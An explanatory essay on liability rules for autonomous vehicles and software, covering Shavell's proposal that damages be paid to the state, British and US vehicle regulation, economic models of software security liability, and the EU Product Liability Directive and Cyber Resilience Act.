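Liability for car crashes mostly depends on whether a driver was at fault, which makes little sense once nobody is driving. Many legal scholars would make manufacturers strictly liable instead. *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2020) argues that this would reduce the risk of crashes between two driverless cars no more than having no liability at all. Shavell proposes strict liability with the damages paid to the state.

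In an example from Shavell's 2019 working paper, two owners, A and B, each lose $25,000 in a crash, for a total cost to society of $50,000. Without liability, A bears only A's own loss. If the owners have to compensate each other, A pays B $25,000 and receives $25,000 from B, so the crash still costs A $25,000. If they pay the state instead, A bears the $25,000 loss and pays another $25,000 for B's, so the crash costs A $50,000, the same as it costs society.

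The difference affects which car A buys. Suppose A's car and B's come close enough to collide 50 times a year, with a 0.3% chance of a crash each time. If A spent another $1,000 on a safer car, the chance would fall to 0.25%, which would mean 0.025 fewer crashes and save society $1,250. If A stood to lose $25,000 in each crash, the safer car would save A only $625, so A wouldn't buy it. A would buy it if the loss were $50,000, because A would then save the full $1,250.

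Liability also affects how far A travels. Another 1,000 miles a year would cause an expected $750 of harm, but without liability A would bear only half of that, or $375. A would therefore make trips worth $500 that cost society $750.

Making manufacturers compensate the other car's owner doesn't help. A's manufacturer would pay B and recover the expected cost from A, probably through a per-mile fee. B's manufacturer would pay A, so A would again face a cost of only $25,000 per crash.

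| Rule | What a crash costs A | Does A get the safer car? | Does A travel too much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | No | Yes |
| Owners strictly liable to each other | $25,000 | No | Yes |
| Manufacturers strictly liable to the other owner | $25,000, through the mileage fee | No | Yes |
| Manufacturers liable to the other owner only if the car isn't safe enough | $25,000 | Yes | Usually |
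| Owners or manufacturers strictly liable to the state | $50,000 | Yes | No |

Shavell proved in 1980 that liability couldn't lead both injurers and victims to the right activity levels. The proposal avoids this limit because each side can bear the whole loss if neither receives the other's payment.

It also keeps the usual advantage of strict liability over a fault rule. A court doesn't have to decide whether sensors should detect black ice or how long a company should have tested a new material.

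The claim that ordinary manufacturer liability achieves nothing depends on buyers knowing how safe each car is. If buyers ignored safety, a manufacturer without liability would have no reason to make the $1,000 improvement. Liability for the other car's loss would make the improvement worth $625 to the manufacturer, whether it paid the other owner or the state. Because this is less than the improvement's cost, the manufacturer would have to be liable for the losses in both cars before it made the improvement. Shavell suggests that independent testers could inform buyers, but the next software update may make a safety rating obsolete.

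### Objections to Shavell's proposal

Victims would receive no damages. Shavell replies that people can insure themselves against injury and damage, which compensates them more cheaply than lawsuits do. This reply is less convincing for an uninsured pedestrian, so lawmakers might first have to make such insurance universal.

A and B could also save $50,000 between them by hiding their crash, so Shavell would require the vehicles' electronic systems to report crashes automatically. He is unsure whether to recommend the rule for other kinds of accident, largely because people could conceal those more easily.

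Driverless cars will share the road with ordinary ones for decades. Shavell says the state could collect damages from everyone, since doing so would give human drivers the right incentives too. If they remained under a negligence rule, they would still drive too much.

The rule would need an exception for fleets. If one taxi company owned both cars, it would already bear the full $50,000 loss. Having to pay the state another $50,000 would lead it to spend too much on preventing collisions between its own vehicles. Shavell assumes that the parties to a crash are strangers who make their decisions separately, an assumption that may become less realistic as fleets grow.

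### Authorisation in Britain and crash reports in the United States

Britain plans to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough before it drives itself on public roads, while US federal regulators rely more on what happens afterwards. Neither country has adopted Shavell's rule.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. CMS expects it to be fully in force, including the authorisation system, in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The Act calls for safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The UK government's consultation on ten draft principles ran from June to September (*Automated vehicles*, 2026).

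A standard based on how well a vehicle drives should go out of date more slowly than one based on its equipment. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) notes that the principles will also influence how officials judge vehicles already in use, so authorisation need not be the last check. But once vehicles become much safer than careful human drivers, this standard will no longer require improvement, and liability would have to provide the incentive to improve.

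Under an earlier British Act, from 2018, when a car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then claim the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Victims therefore don't have to sue a software company. The rule covered only vehicles on an official list, and Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) reported in June that the list was still empty.

Britain is also trying to stop misleading descriptions of what a car can do. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that in July the government proposed rules on marketing terms. These rules could help buyers judge the risk, as Shavell's argument requires.

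US manufacturers have traditionally certified their own new cars as meeting federal standards, although some states require permits for driverless cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It issued the current version of the reporting order in April 2025, effective 16 June, and asked in 2026 to extend the reporting. The order is part of a federal framework that, according to Sedgwick (2025), aims to protect safety and remove unnecessary regulatory barriers.

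The 2025 order reduced the crash information the regulator receives about driver assistance. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* explains that companies no longer have to report a crash just because the car was towed. They must still report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, if the car hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag deployed.

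Minor crashes can reveal a fault sooner because there are more of them. Suppose a system is normally involved in 10 serious crashes and 200 minor ones a year, and an update makes both 30% more common. A rise from 10 to 13 could easily be chance, but a rise from 200 to 260 almost certainly isn't. Shavell's rule would need even fuller reports, because the state would have to know about every crash to collect the damages.

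The British system offers more protection against a start-up that couldn't pay for the harm it caused. The American system lets vehicles onto the road sooner, which produces evidence about their safety but depends more on the manufacturer's ability to pay. A country could authorise vehicles and also collect reports of minor crashes, which regulators need to tell whether a software update has made an authorised vehicle less safe.

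### Why software makers seldom pay

Software makers know more than regulators about their products, and many could pay large damages awards. But they face little threat of liability, mainly because users seldom have a good legal claim. Licences commonly disclaim responsibility for losses, and Lawfare's *Bad Code* discusses court decisions that interpreted such licences against users. Many losses are also too small for any one user to sue over.

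Attackers make claims harder still, because a software maker can argue that a criminal caused the loss, and victims can rarely find the criminal. In *Information Security and Externalities*, Schneier points out that the software maker, the person who wrote the attack tool, the attacker and the network owner all contribute to an attack, yet the network owner bears the whole cost. He would divide responsibility among them.

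Insurers can struggle to cover software attacks because one flaw may affect many customers at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million in an attack. If the attacks are unrelated, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely receive more than twenty. If all the companies use the same software and one flaw would expose all of them, the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of 1,000 claims, or $1 billion. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second. Compulsory insurance would therefore be harder to provide for software than for cars.

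### Why full liability may not be best for software

Even a company that paid for every loss might protect its users in the wrong way. Lam (2015), in *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, studies a software maker that can deter attacks by building secure software and can also search for flaws later. When the maker announces a flaw, users have to spend time installing a patch, a burden the maker doesn't bear.

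Suppose a program has a 50% chance of attack, or 20% if its maker spends $13 per user on secure design. An attack costs each user $200. If the maker finds the flaw before attackers do, users can install a patch that takes time worth $20 and reduces the loss from an attack to $20. An ordinary search costs $4 per user and has a 50% chance of finding the flaw before attackers do, while an intensive search costs $14 per user and has a 90% chance.

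The table shows what the maker would do if it had to pay the regulator a fine equal to all, half or none of users' losses from attacks. Total cost includes security work, patching and those losses.

| Policy | What the maker does | Total cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| No fine or standard | Nothing | $100.00 |
| Full fine | Intensive search | $51.00 |
| Secure design required, no fine | Secure design | $53.00 |
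| Secure design required, full fine | Secure design and intensive search | $52.60 |
| Secure design required, half fine | Secure design and ordinary search | $49.00 |

Once the design is secure, finding the flaw first saves the maker $36 in fines but saves society only $16, because patching takes $20 of each user's time. A maker facing the full fine therefore searches more than is best for society. If the law doesn't require secure design, the maker also skips that step, because it expects to find most flaws later.

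Lam proves that full liability generally leads to both mistakes, and that a standard combined with partial liability can correct them. In the example, any fine between about 22% and 69% of users' losses would work with the standard. Lam's reason for using both tools differs from Shavell's, since the software maker in Lam's model can't escape payment.

The example also suggests that having some liability can matter more than choosing the ideal share. The full fine alone saves $49 per user compared with doing nothing, and the best combination saves only $2 more. Lam acknowledges that full liability would be enough if the maker also had to pay for users' time. Automatic updates would have much the same effect, because they make patching almost free.

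Lam leaves out prices, which are important in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011). In that paper's model, users who don't install patches also put other users at risk. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, a summary of the research, explains that if the maker has to compensate users for attacks, it may raise its price so that fewer people use the software. In Shavell's analysis, higher prices usefully discourage a dangerous activity, but here they can keep people from using software whose benefits exceed its risks.

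August and Tunca find that a standard can do better than liability when zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before a patch exists, are rare enough. If such attacks are common and patching isn't too expensive, the best policy is to make the software maker pay part of users' patching costs, which it could do by giving a discount to customers who install patches promptly. *Security Patch Management*, which models how a software maker and a business customer time their updates, also finds that sharing these costs can achieve the social optimum, while liability alone can't.

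These results are theoretical. A regulator would need to know how common zero-day attacks are for a particular product to apply them, and that frequency could change quickly.

### Liability and a security standard in the European Union

The EU is introducing liability and a standard together. Its Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, even if they weren't negligent. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected in May from 9 December.

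Member states have until 9 December to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that, with less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve countries had draft laws. According to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), Germany's new law takes effect on the same day and covers apps and lost data.

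The directive removes several protections for software makers. They can't use a contract to exclude this liability, and they remain liable if a hacker's actions contributed to the harm. Courts can order them to disclose evidence. As Reed Smith explains, courts can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. The development risks defence remains available in most countries.

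But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property not used solely for work, or loss of data not used for work at all. A hospital or shop that loses money when its network fails gains no new right to sue. The directive therefore does little for the network owners Schneier had in mind.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets a standard for hardware and software that applies regardless of who the victims are. From 11 December 2027, when its main requirements take effect, products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market. Manufacturers must also provide free security updates, in most cases for at least five years (Stanislavova 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*).

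Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, but independent bodies must check higher-risk ones such as firewalls. The maximum fine is €15 million, or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for companies with turnover above €600 million. Authorities can also take a product off the market, which works even if its maker can't pay a fine.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and give details within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). These reports should help the authorities learn which products attackers are targeting, but they can't reveal flaws that only the manufacturer knows about, because the duty to report begins only when the manufacturer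 learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw.

The Act doesn't cover free software that volunteers share without trying to earn money from it, and it places lighter duties on foundations that support free software for commercial use. This makes sense where the developers have few assets and make no profit, because heavy duties might stop them from publishing. A company that builds the free code into its own commercial product must still make that product secure.

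Some requirements are deliberately broad so that they don't become outdated. For example, the Act requires "state of the art" protection for data but doesn't name an encryption method. In late 2026 the US National Security Agency and eight large technology companies urged organisations to switch to new forms of encryption after AI companies made undisclosed discoveries. A regulation that named an older method might have needed amendment, whereas the meaning of "state of the art" can change with technology. But a manufacturer can't be sure exactly when its existing encryption stops being good enough. This uncertainty can lead to too much care or too little, as Kolstad and colleagues showed for uncertain court standards.

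The theory supports this combination fairly well. The standard covers business losses that the directive leaves out, and liability gives manufacturers a reason to fix problems that officials never check. The combination still deals poorly with small losses, though the Act partly addresses this by amending the EU's directive on representative actions, which lets approved organisations sue on behalf of many consumers.

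### Safe harbours in American proposals

Americans have debated similar measures for years. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) found little sign of agreement on whether claims should rest on negligence or product liability. The White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for legislation that would make software makers liable and stop those with market power from fully disclaiming responsibility. It also proposed a safe harbour, which would give companies a defence if they followed secure development practices.

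Jim Dempsey, a specialist in cybersecurity law, has proposed a more detailed version. According to Vumetric's *On Software Liabilities* (2024), his proposal would make software makers liable for easy flaws that they should have found and fixed. A safe harbour would protect makers with good development practices from claims over flaws that no one could reasonably expect them to catch. Courts would judge the flaws in between. Resilient Cyber reports Dempsey's concern that leaving everything to individual court cases would be too slow.

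A safe harbour that covers only hard-to-find flaws would not necessarily make software less secure. Suppose removing a shared default password costs $1,000 and prevents $1 million of expected harm, while finding a deeply hidden flaw would cost $5 million and prevent the same amount. Under strict liability, the maker would remove the password, leave the hidden flaw and expect to pay $1 million in damages. With the safe harbour, the maker would fix the same flaws but no longer pay those damages. This would lower the software's price but leave users to bear the loss.

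The categories would need frequent revision. If a new tool cut the cost of finding the hidden flaw to $100,000, the maker ought to look for it, but an old safe harbour would still protect a maker that didn't. Under the EU's rules, courts consider whether a product met mandatory safety requirements, but its maker can still be sued if it did. A European maker whose program could damage users' data would therefore have more reason to use the new tool before regulators required it.
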